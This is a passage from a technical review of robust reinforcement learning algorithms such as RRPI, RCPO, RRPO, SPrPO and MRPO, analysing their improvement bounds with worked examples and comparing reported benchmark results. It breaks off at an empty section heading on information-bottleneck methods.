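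The RAPO paper states the relation as an equality. In their proof, Kim and Sreenath draw the next state from the new policy's worst-case model, $P_{\pi'}$, but then treat its average value as if the state had been drawn from the old policy's worst-case model. The two sides are equal only if $P_{\pi'}$ is also a worst choice against the old policy's values in every state the new policy visits.

Li and colleagues argue that the inequality seems unavoidable, and their three-state example shows why. In a version with rewards, an adversary sends a courier from a depot down road A or road B, and the next step leads back to the depot. Road B always costs 1. On road A, the courier can pay a toll of 2 or use a free lane. Under the old policy, the courier pays the toll, so the adversary always chooses A, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted return from the depot is $-9.47$. Under the new policy, the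 courier uses the free lane, so the adversary switches to B and the return is $-4.74$.

The two policies differ only on road A, which the new policy never visits in its worst-case model. The average robust advantage is therefore 0, but the true gain is 4.74, all of it because the adversary switches to a less harmful road.

The gain in worst-case return also has an upper limit. The new policy's worst-case return is at most its return in $P_\pi$, the old policy's worst-case model, where the ordinary lemma applies. The gain is therefore at most the robust advantage averaged over the states that the new policy visits under $P_\pi$. In that model the courier saves the toll on every trip, so the limit is 9.47.

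The inequality helps prove monotonic improvement, because a positive average robust advantage still guarantees a gain. It is less helpful for proving convergence, which requires an upper bound on how far a policy is from the best one. Li and colleagues note that a property used in standard convergence proofs fails for this reason.

Robust policy mirror descent updates the policy separately in each state, maximising the average robust action value minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Keeping the old policy would give a robust advantage of 0 and no penalty, so the chosen update has a robust advantage of at least 0 in every state. The worst case therefore does not get worse, whichever states the new worst-case model leads to. With exact values and increasing step sizes, the method needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.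 The argument applies to a table of states, where each state can be updated separately, but in a neural network a change that helps in one state can hurt in another.

Kim and Sreenath's appendix contains another bound that could in principle be used to guarantee that an update does not lower the worst-case return. For a KL ball with budget $\delta$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's worst-case return is at most $\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)^2$ below its nominal return. An update that raises the nominal return by more than this amount must therefore raise the worst-case return too. But with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, no update can meet this condition, because the required increase is 12.7 and no policy can return more than 10.

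### Robust regularised policy iteration

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves monotonic improvement without limiting the step size. Its method, RRPI, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset without trying out actions in the environment. The uncertainty set represents what the data do not determine about the transitions.

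RRPI subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$:

$$\hat\eta(\pi,P,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. At each iteration the reference is the current policy $\pi_i$, and the next policy $\pi_{i+1}$ maximises the minimum of $\hat\eta$ over the uncertainty set. The proof fits on one line:

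$$J(\pi_i)=\min_P\hat\eta(\pi_i,P,\pi_i)\ \le\ \min_P\hat\eta(\pi_{i+1},P,\pi_i)\ \le\ \min_P\eta(\pi_{i+1},P)=J(\pi_{i+1}).$$

The first equality holds because the penalty is zero when the policy equals its reference. The first inequality holds because $\pi_{i+1}$ is the maximiser, and the second because the average penalty is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

This avoids the switching problem because each candidate is evaluated on its own worst model. The harmful update in the two-environment example would score at most 5, so it would not be chosen over the current policy, which scores 10. However, each iteration has to solve a max-min problem exactly. Without the penalty, this would be the original robust problem, so the theorem assumes that we can already solve a very similar problem.

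With a rectangular set, the solution $\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\pi_i(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the best worst-case action value, including the penalty. If two equally likely actions have values of 10 and 9, the better one's probability rises to 73% with $\alpha=1$ but only to 52% with $\alpha=10$.

The practical algorithm replaces the uncertainty set with an ensemble of neural networks that learn the transitions from the data. For each state and action, the value target uses the network that predicts the worst outcome. This can be a different network at every step, so the method in effect protects against a rectangular uncertainty set. Training uses sampled estimates and approximate updates, which the theorem does not cover.

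The evaluation of RRPI used 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, covering the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. RRPI averaged 89.1 over four training runs per dataset, and the next best method, PMDB, averaged 88.2. RRPI scored highest on 11 datasets, only one of which was for HalfCheetah. Its 16.5-point lead on one Walker2d dataset accounts for its entire lead in the average.

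Lin and colleagues provide stronger evidence by replacing the worst network in their method with a randomly chosen one. The score fell on all 18 datasets, by between 1% and 72%, and results varied more between training runs. The worst-case target helps when data are scarce. But the tests did not alter mass, friction or other conditions, so they measure robustness to errors in a learned model, not to a changed environment.

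### Adding constraints

Some tasks also have a constraint, such as the safety budget discussed under domain randomisation. When the dynamics are uncertain, the constraint should hold in every model of the set. The worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the constraint, and a single policy update can change both.

Robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), the algorithm of Sun and colleagues, handles the two separately. One iteration goes as follows.

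1. Search by gradient descent for the current policy's worst model for the reward, and separately for its worst model for the constraint.
2. Improve the reward in its worst model, within a trust region of KL radius $\delta$.
3. Find the policy closest to the result that satisfies an estimate of the constraint, computed in the constraint's worst model.

Combining the last two steps into one problem could leave no solution when the current policy already violates the constraint.

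The trust region uses the worst models of the current policy, because those of the next policy are unknown. Sun and colleagues bound the effect of this substitution. If the current policy meets the constraint,

$$J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(2L+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

$M$ is the largest ratio between the visits to a state under two models in the set, $L=\sqrt{|A|}/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $|A|$ actions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. The paper describes this as guaranteed improvement, but the right side is never positive, so the theorem only limits the loss. The limit is also loose: with four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.01$ and the most favourable values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, it permits a loss of 283 when returns lie between 0 and 10. For the limit to drop below 10, $\delta$ must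 be smaller than about 0.0000125. A similar bound limits how far the next policy can violate the constraint.

Another common approach maximises the objective plus $\lambda$ times the constraint value, raising $\lambda$ until the policy satisfies the constraint. In an ordinary constrained MDP, strong duality holds under mild conditions, so the best value found with the right $\lambda$ equals the best value under the constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality can fail when the transitions are uncertain.

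In their example, an agent starts in a home state and earns an objective reward of 1 for each step there. Each step in a second state earns a constraint reward of 1 instead. One action always stays at home. The other, which the policy takes with probability $x$, leaves for one step with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A high chance of leaving is worst for the objective, and a low chance is worst for the constraint. With $\gamma=0.5$, the worst-case values are

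$$V_0=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875x},\qquad V_1=\frac{0.125x}{0.5+0.0625x}.$$

Ma and colleagues require $V_1\ge1$ and report a gap of 21/22, but $V_1$ is at most 0.22, so no policy meets that requirement. The example does work with a lower threshold, such as $V_1\ge0.1$. The best choice is then $x=0.42$, with an objective value of 1.727. Their formulas give a value of 1.755 for the pricing problem, so the gap is 0.027.

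No value of $\lambda$ leads to the right policy here. At $\lambda\approx2.45$, always staying and always trying to leave both score 2.00, while $x=0.42$ scores 1.97. At any other value, one of the two extremes scores higher than every other policy. Training could therefore jump between a policy that violates the constraint and one that gives up more reward than necessary.

The gap also depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose the agent makes one random choice at the start of the episode, either to try to leave throughout, with probability 0.45, or to stay at home throughout. This policy meets the constraint with an objective value of 1.755, which closes the gap. Ma and colleagues mention a proof of strong duality for a different class of policies, and they stress that a Lagrangian method can still converge when there is a gap.

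The paper's algorithm, RRPO, uses no Lagrange multipliers. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the next update raises that constraint's worst-case value. Otherwise, the update improves the objective, and the algorithm stores the best compliant policy found so far. After $T$ iterations, the stored policy's shortfall from the optimal compliant policy is of order $1/\sqrt T+c$, where $c$ is the largest total variation distance between two models in the uncertainty set.

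The first version of the paper left out $c$. Discussion during public review revealed that the proof had bounded negative advantages incorrectly. After the correction, more training guarantees a near-optimal policy only if the uncertainty set is small. In a grid world with slippery floors, RRPO still learned a longer, safe route, while the non-robust method it builds on took the shortest route and risked violating the constraint.

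### Perturbing the network instead of the environment

Pruning or quantising a network changes the policy but not the environment. Wang and colleagues study this kind of change in language-model agents and extend the TRPO bound to a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Let $\xi$ be a random perturbation of the network, such as noise on its internal signals, and let $\Delta_\xi$ be the change in return when an update is applied to the perturbed policy. The environment stays the same, so the TRPO bound holds for each $\xi$. Averaging over $\xi$ gives a lower bound $m$ on the mean improvement. A positive mean does not prevent losses under many individual perturbations, just as a rising average does not protect the worst environment. Wang and colleagues therefore bring in the variance $v$ of $\Delta_\xi$ and prove that

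$$\Pr\Big(\Delta_\xi\ge m-\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,v}\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\beta.$$

If the mean improvement $m$ is at least as large as the square root, the update helps with probability at least $1-\beta$. This requires a mean improvement of at least three standard deviations for $\beta=0.1$ and about ten for $\beta=0.01$. The required improvement grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so this approach cannot give a worst-case guarantee.

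The variance can matter as much as the mean. If $m=2$ and the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance of a loss is at most 6%. Doubling the standard deviation raises this maximum to 20%. For normally distributed noise, Wang and colleagues bound the variance by multiplying each perturbed component's noise variance by its sensitivity and adding the results. Training should therefore apply less noise to the components where a small disturbance changes the expected improvement most.

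They also prove that repeated updates of this kind lead to a perturbation-robust policy, but only under severe conditions. For the success rate to have at most a 10% chance of falling more than 10 percentage points below its perturbed average, the theorem requires $\beta$ of about 0.00001, which means a mean improvement of more than 300 standard deviations at every update. The definition of robustness is also weak, because it compares each perturbed return with the average perturbed return, so a policy that fails under every perturbation counts as robust.

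The practical algorithm, SPrPO, multiplies the signals in the network's feed-forward channels by random factors close to 1. After each update it estimates the sensitivity of every channel from the same batch of episodes and reduces the noise on sensitive ones. It increases the overall noise when the gradient is large, because a large gradient is a rough sign that the policy can still improve. The theorem does not apply to SPrPO, although it motivates the algorithm, because the policy update uses PPO's clipping.

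Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on WebShop, where the agent searches for and buys products, and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Uniform noise" applies the same amount of noise to every channel during training.

| Change to the trained network | WebShop, ordinary training | WebShop, uniform noise | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary training |
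|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 50.6 | 60.0 | 87.6 |
| Random noise on channels | 18.7 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 65.0 |
| 5% of channels removed at random | 12.2 | 11.3 | 20.9 | 54.6 |
| 20% of channels pruned | 2.3 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 41.7 |
| 40% of weights pruned (70% in ALFWorld) | 42.0 | 34.3 | 50.2 | 41.1 |
| Weights stored with 6 bits | 45.2 | 39.8 | 55.7 | 87.0 |

Pruning a fifth of the feed-forward channels almost eliminated the ordinary agent's performance on WebShop and roughly halved it on ALFWorld. A wrong action early in a long task can ruin the rest of it, and both environments reject actions in the wrong format. SPrPO lost less performance in every WebShop test and generally on ALFWorld too, but channel pruning still cut its WebShop success rate by about four fifths.

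Agents trained with uniform noise or adversarial perturbations did worse than ordinary agents in every WebShop test, including the tests with noise. The adversarial perturbations had to be scaled down for training to be stable. When Wang and colleagues stored the weights with only 4 bits, success rates on WebShop fell below 10% for every method.

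## Monotonic robust policy optimisation (MRPO)

*Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces MRPO, an algorithm intended to raise both the average and the worst-case return. Domain randomisation neglects the worst environments, while EPOpt discards every episode outside the worst fraction. MRPO trains on the worst environment plus a selection of others. The paper also gives a proof that the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next, but the proof assumes that the same environment remains the worst, and the possibility that it changes is the hardest part of the problem.

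### The bound, term by term

Let $p_w$ be the environment in which the old policy $\pi$ has its lowest return, and let $\nu$ be the distribution from which training draws environments. The bound holds for any new policy $\pi'$ and any $\nu$:

$$\eta(\pi',p_w)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu}\big[\eta(\pi',p)\big]-\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu}\big[\epsilon(p_w,p)\big]-\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d(\pi,\pi').$$

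The first term on the right is the new policy's average return, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

The second term penalises the distance between the worst environment and the rest. For each time step, we average the total variation distance between the next-state probabilities of $p_w$ and $p$ over the states and actions that occur at that step when the old policy runs in $p_w$. The largest of these averages is $\epsilon(p_w,p)$.

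The third term penalises the policy step. The distance $d(\pi,\pi')$ is defined in the same way, but compares the action probabilities of the two policies.

The squares in the denominators come from differences that build up over time. If two environments differ by $\epsilon$ at each step, two runs that start together will have diverged by step $t$ with probability at most $t\epsilon$, and their rewards can then differ by up to $2r_{\max}$. Summing $2r_{\max}\,t\epsilon\,\gamma^t$ over all steps gives the environment penalty. The same kind of sum gives the policy penalty, which counts the policy step twice because the argument compares the old policy in $p_w$ first with the new policy in $p_w$ and then with the new policy in $p$.

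At $\gamma=0.99$, the environment penalty is 19,800 times the maximum reward times the average distance. Returns lie between $-100\,r_{\max}$ and $100\,r_{\max}$, so the penalty exceeds the width of this range once the average distance passes about 0.01.

The earlier walker example shows how loose the bound is. The walker's return is 100 on the safe floor and about 50 on the slippery one, and the two floors are 0.01 apart. If training draws each floor half of the time, the average return is 75 and the average distance is 0.005, so the penalty is 99. If the policy does not change, the bound guarantees a return of at least $75 - 99 = -24$ on the slippery floor. This is uninformative, because the walker's rewards are never negative and its return therefore cannot fall below 0.

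### Choosing which environments to train on

Maximising the right-hand side over both the policy and $\nu$ would take too much computation, so MRPO alternates between them. It first holds the policy fixed and scores each environment by its return minus its share of the environment penalty. It then updates the policy on the environments with high enough scores.

1. Draw 100 environments uniformly from the parameter ranges.
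2. Run the current policy in each of them and record its return $\hat\eta(p)$. Jiang and colleagues used one episode per environment.
3. Find the environment $p_w$ with the lowest return.
4. Compute the score $\hat\eta(p)-\kappa\,\lVert p-p_w\rVert$ of each environment, where $\kappa$ is a constant that engineers tune.
5. Keep every environment whose score is at least $\hat\eta(p_w)$.
6. Update the policy with PPO on the episodes from these environments.

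Suppose only friction varies and $\kappa=1000$. The worst environment has a friction of 0.2 and a return of 800, so an environment is kept if its score is at least 800.

| Friction | Return | Distance from the worst | Score | Decision | Dropped if $\kappa$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 0 | 800 | Keep | Never |
| 0.4 | 1,050 | 0.2 | 850 | Keep | 1,250 |
| 0.6 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 1,100 | Keep | 1,750 |
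| 0.8 | 1,100 | 0.6 | 500 | Drop | 500 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 1,200 | Keep | 1,500 |

MRPO drops only the environment with friction 0.8. It keeps the one with friction 0.4, which has a lower return but is close to the worst environment, and the one with friction 1.0, which is farther from the worst environment but has a high enough return to compensate. EPOpt with $\epsilon=0.2$ would train only on the environment with friction 0.2.

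The last column shows the effect of $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is at most 500, MRPO keeps all five environments and is the same as domain randomisation. Above 1,750, it keeps only the worst one. In between, it favours environments that are either close to the worst one or much easier. Jiang and colleagues intend this mixture to stop the policy from getting trapped in the worst environment.

However, the rule can drop an environment with almost the lowest return. If the return at friction 1.0 were 810 instead of 2,000, this environment would be the second worst, but MRPO would drop it for any $\kappa$ above 12.5. This is a drawback because an environment that is almost the worst, and very different from the worst, is the most likely to become the new worst after an update that ignores it.

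### A valid penalty leaves only the worst environment

Jiang and colleagues report that the penalty coefficient from their theorem would leave very few episodes for training, which is why they tune $\kappa$ instead. The theorem itself shows how few. Apply it with no change of policy and with $\nu$ concentrated on a single environment $p$. It becomes

$$\eta(\pi,p_w)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi,p)-\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon(p_w,p).$$

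The right-hand side is the score of $p$ under the theoretical penalty, and the left-hand side is the threshold for keeping $p$. No environment can therefore score above the threshold, so the rule keeps only the worst environment and any that tie with it exactly.

Conversely, if a score exceeds the threshold, $\kappa$ is too small for the bound to hold. In the example, friction 1.0 scores 1,200. If $\kappa=1000$ were valid, the return at friction 0.2 would be at least 1,200, but it is 800. The smallest $\kappa$ that satisfies the inequality for all five returns is 1,750, at which MRPO keeps friction 0.2 and friction 0.6, which tie exactly.

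With the penalty used in the proof, MRPO trains almost entirely on the worst environment, which does not directly improve average performance. Tuning $\kappa$ makes it train on many environments, but the bound no longer justifies the choice of environments, so the guarantee is lost.

### What the monotonicity theorem assumes

The theorem states that each policy's return in its own worst environment is at least as high as the previous policy's return in its worst environment. The bound instead compares the new policy's return in the previous policy's worst environment with the new policy's average return, so two steps are missing between the bound and the theorem.

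The first is to show that the new policy does better than the old one in $p_w$. If $\nu$ covers several environments, the bound shows this only when the average return rises by more than the policy penalty. But changing the action probabilities by $d$ can change the return in an environment by at most $2r_{\max}d/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is half of that penalty. The bound can therefore guarantee an increase only if the policy changes much less in the states it visits in $p_w$ than in those it visits in other environments. The bound in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the square of the policy step. If $\nu$ is concentrated on $p_w$, the 2015 bound applies directly, and MRPO's bound adds nothing.

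The other missing step is the switch to a new worst environment. Jiang and colleagues assume that the worst-case returns in successive iterations are similar, citing the limit on the policy step. The limit does keep them close. For example, if no environment's return changes by more than 1 point, the lowest return cannot change by more than 1 point either. But the lowest return can still fall, and a loss of 1 point per update would satisfy the assumption every time while adding up to 1,000 points after 1,000 updates.

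In the earlier example of two environments with returns of 10 and 12, training on the worse one lowered the worst-case return from 10 to 5. MRPO would include the better environment only if $\kappa$ times the distance between them were at most 2. With a larger $\kappa$, MRPO would train only on the worse one and make the same harmful update.

An unfinished draft, *Robust Policy Gradient* (2023), puts a price on the switch instead of assuming it away. Its bound compares the new policy's worst-case return with an estimate based on the old policy, and subtracts a penalty that includes

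$$\frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\big(\beta^2+2\alpha\beta\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the policy step and $\beta$ is the largest difference in any transition probability between the two policies' worst models. If the worst model stays the same, $\beta=0$ and only TRPO's penalty remains. If it changes, the added penalty can be large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.01$, the added penalty alone is 294, while no policy can return more than 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. According to the draft, MRPO also has no finite-sample analysis, meaning that nobody has calculated how many episodes it needs.

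*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly bounds the right quantity, the new worst-case return minus the old one, but for disturbed actions rather than changed dynamics. RRPI does cover changed dynamics, and Lin and colleagues also prove that its policies converge to an optimal robust policy if every iteration is solved exactly. MRPO's theorem does not establish what its policies converge to, and a worst-case return that never falls can still level off far below the optimum.

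### Parameter distance as a substitute

Measuring the total variation distance between two simulators at every step would take a lot of computation, so MRPO uses the distance between their parameters instead. Jiang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the parameters $p$, which means that a change in $p$ alters the probability of any next state by at most a constant times the size of the change.

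Deterministic simulators violate this assumption. If a robot's mass changes even slightly, the same action leads to a slightly different next state, so the probability of the original next state falls from 1 to 0. The total variation distance is therefore 1 for almost any two masses, and the theoretical penalty is as large for masses of 6 and 6.01 as for masses of 6 and 9.

Parameter distance is more sensible in this respect, because similar masses usually lead to similar motion. A Wasserstein distance like the one in SPiDR would also capture this, but would require a different proof.

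Parameter distance can also be large when the dynamics are identical. In the walker tests of Kim and Sreenath, for example, the frictional force was the same at every friction setting from the nominal value upwards. MRPO would still penalise environments in such a range for being far apart.

The distance also depends on the parameters' units. In the hopper experiments, density ranges from 750 to 1,250 and friction from 0.5 to 1.1. If these values are not rescaled and $\kappa=60$, an environment whose density differs by 20 from that of the worst environment is kept only if its return is at least 1,200 points higher. A difference in friction across the whole range requires only 36 points more. The distance would then depend almost entirely on density, although friction mattered more in the tests described below. Rescaling each parameter to the same range removes this imbalance but gives all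 parameters equal weight, which may also be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also noticed that as the number of varying parameters grows, the environments in which the policy does badly tend to be far apart, so a single worst environment does not represent them. In the experiments they therefore replaced it with the worst 10%. MRPO adds an environment to the training set only if its score is at least as high as the scores of all ten worst environments. This rule could exclude the very worst environment if applied to the ten themselves, so presumably they stay in regardless. Keeping them prevents MRPO from excluding an environment that is almost the worst, like the one with a return of 810 in the example, but it can still exclude one that is slightly better than the worst tenth and far from $p_w$.

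The theorem also requires the worst environment in the whole parameter range, but the algorithm samples only 100 environments at random. If the policy fails in a region that covers 1% of the range, all 100 samples miss it in 37% of iterations. With one episode per environment, the lowest return may also be due to bad luck, as in EPOpt.

### Results on six control tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested MRPO on six simulated tasks. In three, a robot runs or hops, and in the other three, a cart must balance one or two poles. The table lists the parameters that varied.

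| Task | Parameter | Training range | Out-of-range tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Density | 750 to 1,250 | 1 to 750 |
| | Friction | 0.2 to 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Hopper | Density | 750 to 1,250 | 1 to 750 |
| | Friction | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Density | 750 to 1,250 | 1 to 750 |
| | Friction | 0.2 to 2.25 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | Cart size | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.025 to 0.05 |
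| | Pole length | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Double pendulum | Length of each pole | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Cartpole | Force | 1 to 20 | 10 |
| | Pole length | 0.05 to 1 | 1 to 6 |
| | Pole mass | 0.01 to 1 | 1 to 6 |

They compared MRPO with domain randomisation and with PW-DR, their version of EPOpt, which trains on the worst 10% of environments. All three methods used PPO, the same number of iterations and four random seeds. The next table gives the average return across the sampled environments and across the worst 10% of them. Each figure is an average over 50 consecutive iterations after training had levelled off.

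| Task | MRPO, average | Domain randomisation, average | PW-DR, average | MRPO, worst 10% | Domain randomisation, worst 10% | PW-DR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,065 | 2,305 | 1,213 | 1,878 | 1,705 | 1,069 |
| Hopper | 2,257 | 2,250 | 1,903 | 2,048 | 1,254 | 1,440 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,537 | 2,970 | 1,810 | 2,167 | 1,883 | 1,279 |
| Inverted pendulum | 929 | 907 | 843 | 351 | 239 | 332 |
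| Double pendulum | 9,185 | 8,253 | 9,222 | 5,137 | 1,355 | 5,450 |
| Cartpole | 999 | 996 | 895 | 988 | 962 | 791 |

MRPO had the highest worst-10% return on five of the six tasks. The exception was the double pendulum, where PW-DR was slightly ahead by both measures, but the differences are small compared with the reported variation, which exceeds 1,400 points for the worst 10%. MRPO's largest gains over domain randomisation were on the hopper, where it scored 794 points more, and on the double pendulum, where it scored almost four times as much.

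MRPO's average score was 240 points lower than domain randomisation's on Walker2d and 433 lower on HalfCheetah. Jiang and colleagues write that MRPO does not significantly reduce the average on any task, but the HalfCheetah gap is several times the reported variation of 98 for MRPO and 30 for domain randomisation. MRPO scored 283 points more in the worst tenth on HalfCheetah, which is less than it lost on average, so someone who cares about both measures equally might prefer domain randomisation there.

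PW-DR trains on the worst 10%, yet it scored lower there than domain randomisation on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and cartpole. Each PW-DR update uses only about ten episodes, against 100 for domain randomisation. The description of PW-DR also does not mention the initial phase of training on all episodes that Rajeswaran and colleagues used to keep EPOpt stable. Part of MRPO's lead over PW-DR may therefore come from a weak baseline.

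The table does not test the monotonicity theorem, because averaging over 50 iterations hides any drop from one update to the next, and the return on the worst tenth of a fresh random sample is not the lowest return over the whole range.

### Lighter robots on slipperier floors

Jiang and colleagues then tested the trained policies outside the training ranges and mapped the returns over a grid of parameter values. On Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and the inverted pendulum, MRPO kept high returns over a larger part of the grid than the other two methods, which hardly generalised. Returns fell mainly as friction or cart size decreased, and density and pole length had less effect.

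They conclude that both the average and the worst-case return during training matter for performance in new environments. This is plausible, but they compared the best policy from each method's training, so the results do not show how well a typical training run would do. The test robots were also always lighter, and the floors more slippery, than in training. Kim and Sreenath later tested values both above and below the training range, but did not include MRPO.

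### Tuning kappa

On the hopper, Jiang and colleagues tried fixing $\kappa$ at 5, 20, 40 and 60. Setting it to 5 gave the best average return, and setting it to 60 gave the best return in the worst 10%. This fits the selection rule, since a larger $\kappa$ removes more of the environments far from the worst one.

Raising $\kappa$ gradually to a high final value gave better results on both measures than any fixed value, and MRPO uses this schedule in practice. EPOpt and CeSoR use similar schedules. MRPO's advantage over PW-DR could therefore come partly from the schedule rather than the distance penalty. Testing both methods with a comparable schedule would help separate the two effects.

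### A later test by another group

In *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), You, Yu and colleagues compared their own method with MRPO as a baseline. They work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Jiang and colleagues developed MRPO, but are a separate group. They trained each method with six seeds and tested it in 100 environments drawn from a bell-shaped distribution over the training ranges. The table compares MRPO with EPOpt and with domain randomisation over uniform ranges.

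| Task | MRPO, average | Domain randomisation, average | EPOpt, average | MRPO, worst 10% | Domain randomisation, worst 10% | EPOpt, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 17.6 | 16.5 | 17.8 | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Hopper | 1,940 | 1,768 | 1,455 | 678 | 442 | 664 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,652 | 2,428 | 2,555 | 2,523 | 1,895 | 2,132 |
| Humanoid | 99.8 | 71.3 | 82.3 | 34.9 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
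| Ant | 2,295 | 2,272 | 2,328 | 2,187 | 2,163 | 2,192 |
| Walker2d | 1,268 | 1,159 | 1,160 | 515 | 461 | 360 |

MRPO clearly outperforms the other two methods in the worst tenth on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The three methods score about the same on Ant, and the differences on Hopper and Walker2d are much smaller than the variation between seeds, which is 641 points for MRPO on Hopper. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, MRPO has the lowest score of the three, though its results also vary widely.

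EPOpt did better here than PW-DR did in the original experiments. It beat domain randomisation in the worst tenth on five of the six tasks, though by a small margin on several. This supports the suspicion that PW-DR was a weak baseline.

MRPO now had a higher average return than domain randomisation over uniform ranges on all six tasks, including the two robots on which it had lost before. But when You and colleagues drew the training parameters from the same bell-shaped distribution as the tests, domain randomisation had the higher average on Reacher, Hopper and Ant.

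The absolute scores differ greatly between the two papers. On Walker2d, MRPO's worst-tenth return was 1,878 in the original paper and 515 in the paper by You and colleagues, even though the latter varied friction over a much narrower range. You and colleagues trained each baseline for 50,000 episodes, which would be 500 iterations if each used 100 episodes, as in the original, so their policies may not have finished learning. They also list no value for $\kappa$ among their MRPO settings, so it is unclear how strongly their version concentrated on the worst environments.

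The method that You and colleagues propose weights environments by rank and needs neither a distance nor $\kappa$. If $x$ is an environment's rank, from 0 for the lowest return to 1 for the highest, its weight is

$$W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k.$$

With $k=0$ all environments count equally, and with $k=21$ the worst tenth receives about 90% of the weight. The version given the test distribution beat MRPO in the worst tenth of environments on every task except HalfCheetah. It also trained on that distribution, whereas MRPO trained on a uniform distribution, so the comparison favours the new method. The new method's theoretical guarantee requires dividing the parameter range into small blocks, whose number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

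In *Learning Robust Policy Against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2022) criticise ensemble methods because they usually need advance knowledge of what may change in the environment and control over the simulator. MRPO needs both, because it has to draw values of $p$ and measure the distances between them.

*Variance Reduced Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning With Policy Gradient* (2024), a later paper from the group behind MRPO, aims to reduce noise in the policy gradient. Randomised environments add to this noise because the same state can have very different values in different environments. The method divides the parameter range into parts and fits a separate baseline for each. On six control tasks, it made domain randomisation learn faster and reach better policies. MRPO might benefit from the same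 change because it mixes the worst environment with much easier ones, but the new method optimises the average return and has no guarantee for the worst case.

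## A contrasting approach: limiting the information a policy uses

MRPO and the methods before it change which environments a policy trains on, or how much each one counts. Information-bottleneck methods instead restrict the policy's input. They add noise to what the policy observes and penalise the amount of information that gets through, without searching for environments where the policy performs poorly. The idea is that a policy that uses only the information its task requires will depend less on details that may change later.

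### The cost of an observation

These methods split the policy in two. An encoder turns the state $s$ into a random code $z$, drawn from a distribution $p(z\mid s)$, and a second network chooses the action from $z$ alone. The mutual information between states and codes measures how much the code reveals about the state:

$$I(Z;S)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big],$$

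where $p(z)$ is the distribution of codes over all states. It is zero if the code has the same distribution in every state.

Suppose a robot observes the grip of the floor (high or low) and the colour of the walls (one of four), and all eight combinations are equally likely. A code that copies both carries 3 bits, while one that copies only the grip carries 1 bit.

Computing $p(z)$ requires an average over every state the policy visits, which is usually intractable. The standard solution replaces it with a fixed prior $q(z)$, such as a standard normal distribution. For any prior,

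$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\big]=I(Z;S)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information, and it requires only the encoder's output for each observed state. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\big],$$

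where $\beta$ is the price of information.

If the encoder gives one coordinate of the code a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty for that coordinate is $\frac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With a mean of 1, the penalty is 2.31 nats when $\sigma=0.1$ but only 0.5 when $\sigma=1$. The penalty is zero for a coordinate that ignores the state, with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. Training therefore pushes the encoder to blur any detail that adds less to the reward than to the penalty.

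### Why less information might help

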